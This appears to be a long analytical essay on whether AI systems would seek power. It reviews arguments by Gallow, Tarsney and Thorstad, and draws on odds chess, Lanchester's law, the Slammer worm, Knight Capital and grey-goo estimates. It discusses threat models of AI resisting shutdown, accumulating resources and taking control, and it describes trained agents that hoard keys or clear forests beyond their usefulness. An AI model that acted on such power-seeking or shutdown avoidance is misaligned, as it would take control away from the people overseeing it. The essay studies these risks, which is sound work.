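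For decisions with several stages, Gallow finds two further biases, one towards keeping present desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards resources, survival, new technology or better thinking. If anything, he thinks, an agent that improves its own mind leaves more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will decide afterwards.

We can't learn much about resources from a single decision, however, because their value lies in what an agent can do with them later. Decisions with several stages are a better test, and in these Gallow, like Turner and colleagues, finds a bias towards more choices. Gathering resources is a common way of getting more choices. Gallow grants that the two may overlap in particular decisions, but insists that they are different. Someone who spends ten years earning a fortune can afford many new things, but has lost the chance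 to spend those years on anything else. Whether gathering resources leaves an agent with more choices depends on the case.

When critics challenged a draft of the paper online, Gallow said objections should target how he had distributed probability over desires, and asked anyone who objected to propose another distribution. So far, most of the debate has relied on some form of random desires, although real AI systems get their goals from training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions Gallow's conclusion that random desires produce "only biases, not guarantees", but still builds on the stronger claim that sufficiently capable agents converge on the same means whatever their final goal.

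### How strong the bias is

Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, thinks the thesis contains an important truth that the critics have missed. He imagines an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and always does whatever has the best expected result by its own standards. Its goals are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, no set of goals is impossible, and it isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Given a choice between more power and less,

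- convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less;
- it is strict if the agent is more likely to choose more power;
- it is absolute if the agent will choose more power with probability 1.

Power here means the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. There are several ways to say that one range is wider than another, and the strength of convergence depends on which one applies:

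| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and something more | Strict |
| Everything the other offers, with room for improvement in every direction | Absolute |
| The same as in the first row, but only after swapping some outcomes | Weak |
| The same as in the second row, but only after swapping some outcomes | Strict |

Room for improvement "in every direction" means the agent can take any result it could have had before and make whichever outcome it prefers a little more likely. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or compute might have this effect, though he admits that this idealises them. If they do, every agent that cares about anything will want more of them and accept at least a small risk to get them. Survival also fits the table, because an agent that survives can choose to do nothing, with roughly the same result as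 being dead, and can usually do other things as well.

Most real choices are between positions that each offer something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the "veto" position, the agent can rule out one of them, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the "boost" position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. The table shows the best average result for two agents, if a perfect outcome is worth 1 and a worthless one 0.

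| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one outcome worthless and three perfect | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and three worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto because it wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers the boost. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't say which position it would choose, or which is more powerful in a sense that would predict its choice.

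Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do everything that the veto or the boost would allow, so no agent of this kind would prefer either of them. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence should therefore predict behaviour much better if an AI system has a good chance of almost complete control, unless its other prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require giving up a lot. If the system has many strong rivals, as even the most powerful people do now, seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want, such as a quiet life, so the thesis is little help in predicting what it will do.

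An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, and a strong enough dislike could outweigh any advantage, which would rule out absolute convergence. But Tarsney thinks that, if we know nothing about the agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so a bias towards power could remain. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be close to random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies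 out of them.

### How much power an agent would seek

Even if an agent wants some power, it may not want enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that many agents would pursue power from the claim that they would pursue it until humanity had permanently lost control. He writes that he hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy every competing country, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

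A common answer is that AI systems may not share these scruples, because training can give them goals that nobody intended. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but points out that it may be trivial, as in a system that values green tea slightly too highly. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

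The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this goal. When he asked whether it would infect people with tumours, it said it would not and gave moral reasons. He concludes that we can't simply assume that future systems will need crude goals or follow them literally.

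This shows that the model understands what people would object to, but according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent can understand this without caring. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with real equipment and a long task. But Thorstad's position doesn't require proof that such systems are safe. He argues that people who predict a catastrophe have to give a reason to expect extreme misalignment, and that examples of slightly wrong goals are not enough.

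One of his three objections to using the theorems for this purpose is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. This helps to explain why a system that was already trying to take control would be hard to stop, but it doesn't show that a system would try. An agent could use a great deal of power, as Turner and colleagues define it, to save whales.

Another objection is that the theorems depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose outcome A at the fork, being switched off, is replaced with a place Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move between 97 harmless activities there, such as counting sheep in different ways. By the earlier method, the best outcome is now on the left 97 times in 100, so most agents should go there. If this is right, designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. But a sensible agent might value all 97 activities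 about equally, in which case counting outcomes was never a good guide to its behaviour.

A defender of the theorems could answer that outcomes should count separately only if they differ in something goals are usually about. Worlds in which the agent stays active may differ in how many paperclips, trees or people they contain, while Dreamland's activities all leave the outside world unchanged. Counting this way restores the bias against shutdown for any agent whose goals concern the outside world, as the goals of useful systems often do. But it requires an assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need hardly any.

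Thorstad's remaining objection is to counting rearrangements of values. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he strongly prefers to help. If we rearrange his values in every possible way, a crime comes out best in three quarters of the cases. It doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become a criminal, because upbringing and experience don't assign values to outcomes at random. He expects the same of an intelligent system with reasonably good training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. To turn the three-in-four result into a forecast, one would need to know how training selects goals, which the theorems don't cover.

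### Accumulation without foresight

All these arguments concern agents that plan. An optimiser can also come to gather resources without knowing what they are for, either because training has rewarded it for doing so or because the copies that gather more outnumber the rest.

A system may learn to collect money if doing so usually came before success during reinforcement learning, whether or not it understands why this helped. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many of them. In new settings, it cut trees down as fast as it could and cleared the forests.

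The trained agent kept gathering keys after they had stopped being useful, whereas a planner would gather them only as long as they helped it to open chests. But a habit like this covers only resources similar to those in training. A planner that ran short of keys might work out how to make some, which an agent with only a habit of picking them up would presumably never do.

Thorstad discounts such examples partly because the systems were very simple, and expects broader training to make these mistakes rarer. That is a reasonable reply to predictions about superintelligence, but the examples are more relevant to systems that accumulate resources without understanding, which may well be simple too. Developers could also accidentally encourage agents to gather resources by training them on long tasks in which extra compute or access often leads to success.

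Selection among copies can favour programs that gather resources, even without training. Hutter imagined a virtual society of programs that compete for limited computing power. Programs that aim to acquire it will tend to get more of it and spread, while the others die out. Before long, most of the remaining programs will compete for resources, whatever goals their designers gave the first generation. Extra capacity wouldn't end the competition, because the programs would soon use it up. Hutter expected them to avoid hostility only if it didn't benefit them, just as modern states mostly compete through trade because war usually harms both sides.

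Given enough rounds of copying, programs with even a small advantage in getting computing time can outnumber the rest. Suppose one program in a million has such an advantage and therefore leaves 10% more copies in each round than the others. If the copies inherit the advantage, its descendants will make up half of all programs after about 145 rounds and more than 99% within 200. This can happen even if no program wants computing time or predicts that it will be useful. Hutter's programs were intelligent, but he noted that bacteria also survive and replicate well without being very intelligent.

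Selection needs copies that inherit their differences and compete for something scarce. Hutter thought that a world with a single mind, or with a powerful enough government, might turn out quite differently. Selection also can't begin until something has started to copy itself, so it doesn't explain how the first program would get onto other people's machines.

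## What resources buy for a weak agent

Suppose a program has acquired a billion dollars, perhaps through a habit left over from training, but understands very little of the world. The money makes it powerful only if it can use it to get results. It could buy computing power, hire people or systems smarter than itself, or try to overwhelm anyone who opposes it.

### Buying compute

Computing power is probably the easiest resource to buy, because chips of the same model are largely interchangeable. Finding something useful for the chips to do is harder. As with any search, extra calculation helps only if the program considers the right possibilities and can recognise a good answer.

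Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without one of the pieces, provides a clear example of this. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had it play without its queen against a fixed opponent and varied how many positions it searched before each move.

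| Positions searched per move | Wins with the ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, the engine got better up to a point and then got worse, because longer searches concentrate more on the opponent's best replies. This is right against an equal, but an engine without a queen can only win if the opponent makes mistakes. Joshi's version searches the opponent's replies briefly and then fixes the proportions in which it considers them, so it keeps considering plausible mistakes. It still searches its own moves as deeply as before.

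Joshi's search won slightly more often with 100 positions a move than the ordinary search did with 800, so a better assumption about the opponent improved play more than an eightfold increase in compute would have. When the engine played without a queen using the ordinary search, its operators had been limiting it to about 800 positions a move because searching more made it play worse. Buying more hardware would not have helped them find the cause.

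### Hiring cleverer minds

A weak agent might get around this by paying someone who knows what is wrong. When Robin Hanson asked in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* how intelligence differs from wealth, one reader called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, such as by buying a new iPhone designed by smart engineers instead of creating one yourself. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then achieve many things that Einstein could not, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

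The iPhone is an unusually easy purchase because the engineers have already finished their work, millions of people have tried it, and the shop will replace a faulty one. So the village idiot could buy a phone as good as anyone's. If he wanted something that nobody sells ready-made, such as a plan for winning an election, he would have to choose the right people, tell them what to do and judge whether they had done it.

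Money doesn't necessarily make it easier to choose a good political adviser. Suppose one in ten is competent. The competent ones always impress the idiot at an interview, and the others impress him half the time. If he interviews a hundred, 10 competent advisers and 45 incompetent ones will impress him, so picking one of these at random gives him an 18% chance of getting a competent one. Interviewing a thousand would leave the odds unchanged. He could afford to give each candidate five independent tests of the same quality, and picking from those who passed all five would raise his chance to 78%. But if incompetent advisers pass because they are charming, the ones who pass the first test will probably pass all five.

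Paying by results avoids this problem when the results are easy to see. In 2026 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run Leela's odds-chess programs, offered $300 to the first strong player who could beat one of them over 30 games. He did not have to work out in advance who that would be. A prize for the best economic policy would be much harder to award, because the judges would need to understand economics.

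Giving instructions is easier now that anyone can rent a capable AI model and tell it what to do in ordinary language. A good adviser, human or artificial, can also help a client work out what he wants, but the client still has to act on good advice. For example, the AI research agents that finished with money left over made little use of the good criticism they received.

The client also has to trust the adviser, who may have different aims and usually knows more about the work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The gap in knowledge is largest when a weak client hires a very able adviser. The client could hire a second adviser to watch the first, but he would then have to judge which of them was telling the truth. If he judges wrongly, his money may still achieve a great deal, but for the adviser's purposes.

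A weak agent can hire other people's intelligence, but even a perfectly honest adviser can sell only abilities that somebody already has. Nathan Rothschild, then perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would now probably cure. Hiring therefore works best in a world where a lot of intelligence is already for sale.

### Overwhelming an opponent

A weak agent might not need anyone's intelligence if it could win by weight of numbers. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers should count in battle. Suppose side A has *A* fighters, each of whom puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and side B has *B* fighters who each put *b* out of action. Then

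B's losses per hour = *a* × *A*

A's losses per hour = *b* × *B*

It follows that the difference between *a* × *A*² and *b* × *B*² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger figure wins if they fight to the end, so

fighting strength = quality × (number of fighters)²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger side does more damage and also spreads its opponent's fire over more targets. If 1,000 fighters meet 500 of equal quality, the larger side wins with about 866 left. To fight on equal terms, each of the 500 would have to be four times as effective. In a force a tenth the size of its opponent, each fighter would have to be a hundred times as effective.

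The law holds only under certain conditions:

- Every fighter can attack any enemy from the start.
- Fighters aim at particular enemies and immediately switch to another when one falls.
- Nobody retreats or gets reinforcements, and quality stays the same.

If the two sides meet in a narrow pass where only a few can fight at once, extra soldiers only replace those who fall. Strength is then quality multiplied by numbers rather than by their square, so a force half the size needs to be only twice as good to match the larger one. The same is true if both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. Real battles rarely meet either set of conditions exactly, and historians and military analysts have had mixed results when comparing the law with casualty figures.

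A clever opponent can also choose which conditions apply. Lanchester's own example was Admiral Nelson's plan before the Battle of Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46. In a straightforward battle between ships of equal quality, the British would lose, because 40² is 1,600 and 46² is 2,116. Nelson planned to cut the enemy line in half and send 32 ships against 23, while the other 8 delayed the remaining 23. The strengths of separate groups add up, which gives

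British: 32² + 8² = 1,088

Enemy: 23² + 23² = 1,058

The smaller fleet now has a slight advantage, although its ships are no better than before. Lanchester's formula defines quality only as how fast each ship does damage, so it leaves out the intelligence of whoever decides where the ships go. A large fleet that doesn't understand what its opponent is doing may never get to use all its ships at once.

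### A queen against a better player

Odds chess is a similar test, because the weaker player starts with more pieces. Leela's developers have set up programs that start without a knight, a rook or a queen and play against people on the website Lichess. The table gives the main results from 2024 to 2026, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. "3 min + 2 s" means that each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move.

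| Leela plays without | Time for the human | Human player | Human score | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| A knight | Various fast limits | David Navara, March 2024 | 7 | 3 |
| A knight | Various fast limits | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
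| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 2 | 14 |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 club players and masters, November 2025 | 9 | 22 |
| A rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | 14.5 | 44.5 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | 20 | 14 |
| A queen | 1 min | Very strong online players, November 2024 to January 2025 | 83 | 363 |

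The Navara and Liang scores come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). A Vietnamese news report, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, confirms both scores and Benjamin's. Most of the other figures come from Kaufman or the project itself, which has an interest in showing that its programs are strong, though the games are public.

These results would have surprised most chess players a few years ago. According to a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Caruana was second in the world rankings when he lost. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that before Nakamura's match with the extra knight, players in the world top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version. Nakamura expected a rook to make much more difference than a knight. The extra rook raised his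 score from 12.5% to 32%, and he also had the first move in eight of those fourteen games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). A third match, in which he had an extra queen but only about a minute per game, was drawn.

An extra queen is normally an enormous advantage in chess, but it may be worth very little to a weaker player. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman estimates that a person with an extra queen needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, just to break even against the Leela chess engine in fast games. So most chess players could not turn the advantage into wins against Leela.

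The extra pieces help more when the human has time to think. In November 2025, players in Jerusalem had an extra rook and 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at its usual fast pace. Leela performed at a rating of 2321 on Elo, the scale of chess playing strength. In fast games with the same handicap against top grandmasters, it had performed at 2909. Slower games seem to have given the humans an advantage of nearly 600 points, and Kaufman puts the usual gap at around 500. The comparison is imperfect because different people played, and many in Jerusalem were teenagers or young adults whose ratings probably lagged behind their real strength.

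Even with 90 minutes, winning was difficult. An analysis program rated the accuracy of the humans' moves, and nobody with an extra rook won a game with accuracy below 97%. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, then won through a series of smaller gains. The five humans who beat it simplified the game into endings where their extra material decided the result.

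Lanchester's law suggests why they were right to trade pieces. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, so the side with less material should avoid even exchanges. By the square law, 9 against 8 is an advantage of about 27%, but after each side loses four, 5 against 4 is an advantage of 56%. A player needs to know this, among other things, to make use of an extra piece. Benjamin also used knowledge of his opponent. According to VnExpress, he won his first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long played badly.

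The results also show how much ability can matter when the material stays the same. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. At 3 minutes plus 2 seconds, Navara scored 75% against an ordinary version of Leela with a setting for weaker opponents. Nine months later, Liang scored 20% against a version trained specifically to play without a piece. That gap of 55 percentage points is bigger than the difference it made to Nakamura's score to have an extra rook instead of an extra knight, though all these matches were short. The new training taught Leela a particular skill. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, notes that finding the best moves matters much less in odds chess than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away a few more pawns.

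A large enough material advantage still wins. When Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, it scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed them an extra second per move, and after several days Xiong won the $300. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that he had lost on his first day and said that practice against the programs that play without a queen had helped him. Winning with a larger advantage takes much less skill. A player with a queen and a rook against a lone king only has to know one simple procedure, however clever the opponent is.

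Chess probably understates what resources can do in one respect. Players move one piece at a time, so they can't attack with all their extra pieces at once, and the main condition of the square law isn't met. An agent with ten thousand machines could use them all simultaneously. But a chess player starts with control of every piece and a full view of the board, whereas an agent that understands little may not even know who its opponents are.

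### Authority and cooperation

Unlike chess players, people who get their way in the real world usually have help from others. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which he writes would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

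Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept that the government is legitimate. Individual cleverness may bring very little power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks this helped it build an empire. He also cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a country's test scores predict its success much better than a person's scores predict their income, though other researchers dispute the quality of the national data. Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, and doubts that one AI will outthink the world.

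If he is right, authority might be the best thing a weak agent could have, since the people who obey it bring their own intelligence. But an agent with authority may still not get what it wants. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, but his mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him, and his wishes had little effect on what the government did. Like the village idiot, an agent that can't judge its ministers will probably end up serving their aims.

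Gaining authority is also a skill. Stalin rose to power by using his control over Communist Party appointments to defeat rivals who were better known as thinkers and speakers. Patel concedes that a politician's skills and drives could exist in a digital mind, and claims only that training AI systems to do things like write code won't necessarily produce them. His argument therefore counts against a narrow idea of intelligence as skill with abstract problems. Under a broader definition that includes dealing with people, the ability to win their trust is part of intelligence.

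A commenter on Patel's essay argued that people have to combine different talents to achieve anything large, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI trained on the right data might understand both physics and people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could work together towards the same goals. This would remove much of the need for authority within the group. The copies would still need authority to get help from anybody else, unless they could take what they wanted without asking.

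## Processes that spread without understanding

Some processes that spread by taking the resources they need have changed the planet or done great damage without any model of the world. Another, which nobody has built, might in theory do far more damage. These processes differ in how fast they grow, what stops them and whether they can adapt when conditions change.

### The oxygen in the air

Cyanobacteria are microbes that live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, and give off oxygen as waste. According to *Stochastic Character Mapping, Bayesian Model Selection, and Biosynthetic Pathways Shed New Light*, they were the only prokaryotes (simple cells without a nucleus) to evolve this kind of photosynthesis. About 2.4 billion years ago, their oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes a rise from at most about one part per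 million to roughly 1%, an increase of about ten-thousandfold or more.

The build-up of oxygen harmed most of the life of the time. Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* that oxygen is toxic to all life, although its build-up later allowed animals to evolve. It also destroyed the methane that had kept the planet warm, and microbes with an older kind of photosynthesis declined, according to *Timing the evolution of antioxidant enzymes in cyanobacteria*. Several severe ice ages occurred at about the same time, and in some of them the ice came close to the Equator. Geologists have had trouble working out whether the oxygen or the ice ages came first, but recent evidence suggests that the oxygen did.

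Oxygen took a very long time to build up. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, think that cyanobacteria's kind of photosynthesis may have evolved as early as 3.5 billion years ago, over a billion years before the oxygen built up. Other estimates of the gap are shorter, such as up to about 600 million years in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*. The usual explanation is that gases and minerals on the early Earth reacted with the oxygen almost as soon as microbes released it. In Horne and colleagues' model, an earlier start to photosynthesis led to a longer wait for oxygen to build up.

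The delay came mostly from the time it took to change the chemistry of a whole planet, and faster copying by the microbes would not have shortened it much. If a bacterium's descendants doubled once a day, there would be about 5 × 10^30 of them after 102 days, roughly the number of bacteria on Earth today. Cyanobacteria could therefore have filled every place that suited them very quickly by geological standards.

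Nothing has stopped them since. They still live almost everywhere that has light and water, and the rest of life adapted to them.

### Adaptation without foresight

Microbes came to survive oxygen because some happened to have enzymes that coped with it slightly better, and those microbes left more descendants. Natural selection can solve a problem this way without anything involved understanding it.

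Selection has no foresight, however. It can't prepare a species for a danger that no ancestor has met, or keep a harmful change because it would be useful a million years later. It also doesn't protect a species from the distant effects of its own success. The first cyanobacteria benefited at once from living on water and sunlight, but hundreds of millions of years later the planet froze, which affected everything alive.

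Evolution's speed in years depends on the length of a generation. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so they can go through about 26,000 generations in a year. At 25 years per generation, humans would need about 650,000 years to go through as many. That is why bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within days. Some adaptations are much harder to reach by small changes, though. Bacteria have been dividing in enormous numbers for billions of years, and only one group ever evolved the ability to make oxygen from water.

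A program that copies itself exactly does not evolve at all, however fast it spreads, because every copy has the same strengths and faults.

### Slammer

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer spread across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer was 376 bytes long, shorter than this paragraph, and simply sent copies of itself to random addresses. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

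*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer account by the same researchers, reports that at least 75,000 machines were infected. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so about one in 57,000 would have led to a vulnerable machine. But each copy of the worm tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so it would have found a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds. Since every new copy started searching immediately, the total should have doubled about every ten seconds, close to what the researchers measured. A list of vulnerable machines would have made each copy's search tens of thousands of times shorter, but the worm searched fast enough to spread in minutes without one.

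After about three minutes, the copies were sending 55 million probes a second and had begun to compete for network capacity. Soon hardly any vulnerable machines were left. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long, yet it infected over 359,000 machines. It probably spread further because more computers had the flaw it used.

The traffic Slammer generated disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre in Washington state, although the worm contained no instructions to do damage. Many of the computers that lost their connection had never been vulnerable to the worm.

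People responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else. The blocking relieved the networks but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the year before, and computers that had installed it were safe throughout.

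The Slammer worm had two errors in the code that picked addresses, so each copy kept cycling through part of the internet and never tried the rest. No copy could detect or correct this. But different copies started at different points and so covered different parts, and with tens of thousands of them the errors hardly mattered.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A very fast program can be ruinous even if it never copies itself. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained how in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

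Knight had installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The old function should have stopped trading once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never tested the function again, so it kept sending orders.

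In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order and about 1,500 a second. This cost the firm an average of $10 million a minute. A clerk following the same faulty instructions at one trade a minute would have made 45 trades before anyone intervened.

The program gained no new access or ability during that time. It needed none, because it already traded with the money and authority of Knight, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its trades followed no plan and achieved nothing useful for Knight, which was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

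The software had no way to detect the problem. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the software. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

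So people had to stop it, and at first they made it worse. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

### Machines that eat the biosphere

The worst imaginable process of this kind would grow about as fast as Slammer and feed on the whole living world. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the first scientists to worry about self-copying machines, in a 1972 lecture. The best-known warning came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building things atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere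 to dust within days.

People called this the "grey goo" problem. Drexler noted that replicators able to wipe out life could be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". They would outcompete living things by copying themselves faster, which wouldn't require them to be intelligent.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to work out how fast this could happen. Freitas estimated that the simplest such machine would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds to build a copy. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, and about 23% of that is carbon, the machines' main material. Going from one machine to as many as that carbon could supply takes 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds each. Freitas's own figure is closer to two hours because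 he assumed that the parts of each new machine would start working before the whole was finished.

Freitas then looked for reasons it would take longer. Machines released in one place and carried by the wind would need nearly a month to reach the whole planet. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut that to 40 minutes, but somebody would have to organise it. The designs of the time also needed a lot of sulphur, which is scarce in living things, so each copy might take up to 41 times as long to make. He thought better designs could probably avoid some such shortages.

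### Waste heat

The most important limit is heat. Building a kilogram of machinery by the methods Freitas thought likely would release about 100 megajoules, about as much as burning two or three litres of petrol. If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds, then by the time they weighed a hundred-thousandth as much as all living things, they would give off more than a quarter as much heat as the Earth's surface receives from the sun.

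If the planet is not to get any hotter after that, the total heat the machines give off each second can't increase. Each time their number doubles, each machine can give off only half as much heat, so the next doubling takes twice as long. The table gives Freitas's estimates of the shortest possible time for the last doubling, for the method he expected and for a far more efficient one that may be possible in theory.

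| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | 100 megajoules per kilogram | 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming in his model) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 46 days | about an hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that machines which warmed the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, leaving plenty of time to respond. That estimate looks too long. He assumed that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10^23 joules, but he estimates elsewhere that all living things contain only about 10^23 joules of chemical energy. If the machines got their energy from the remaining half of the biosphere, they could release only about a tenth of the heat he assumed. The last doubling could then take two months, and all the earlier doublings slowed by the warming limit could take about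 two months more.

The calculation is also hard to apply to machines that understand nothing. They would not slow down to keep the planet cool or to avoid attention unless a designer had built this in. They would copy themselves at full speed until the heat damaged them or burned their food, and that heat would also harm anything alive nearby. An accident would at least begin in one place, where the machines would soon run out of food and could then grow only at the edges. The infrared satellites that Freitas wanted governments to use would easily detect the hot spot.

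Heat would be much less useful for detecting the airborne machines that Freitas calls "grey dust", which would live on sunlight and carbon dioxide from the air. In his example, they block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it three and a half hours later. Their growth stops accelerating when they shade each other, but the sky is dark by then. Dust monitors might detect them sooner. Freitas proposed clearing the air with a net of extremely fine fibres, which other tiny machines, unable to copy themselves, would carry through the atmosphere. Each of a million launch sites would need 88 kilograms of these machines, ready beforehand.

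Freitas and Merkle later acknowledged that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy, and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected to the idea of a defensive shield. Early warning is therefore only a partial answer. Slammer's victims also had a warning, because a patch had been published, but tens of thousands had not installed it.

### Who would build them

A machine that can eat the whole biosphere has to digest wood, leaves, fungi, insects and people, which differ chemically. Freitas thought that such a machine would take long, deliberate work to build and was highly unlikely to arise by accident. Its designers would have to understand a great deal of chemistry, even though the machine itself would not need to.

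He considered simpler machines a more immediate risk, especially those that feed on one energy-rich material found worldwide. His main example was tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, since vehicles would carry the machines from road to road. The world's roads contain about 3 × 10^13 kilograms of asphalt, equal to 0.6% of the weight of all living things. Losing them would be disastrous for transport and trade, but the machines would have nothing to feed on beyond the roads.

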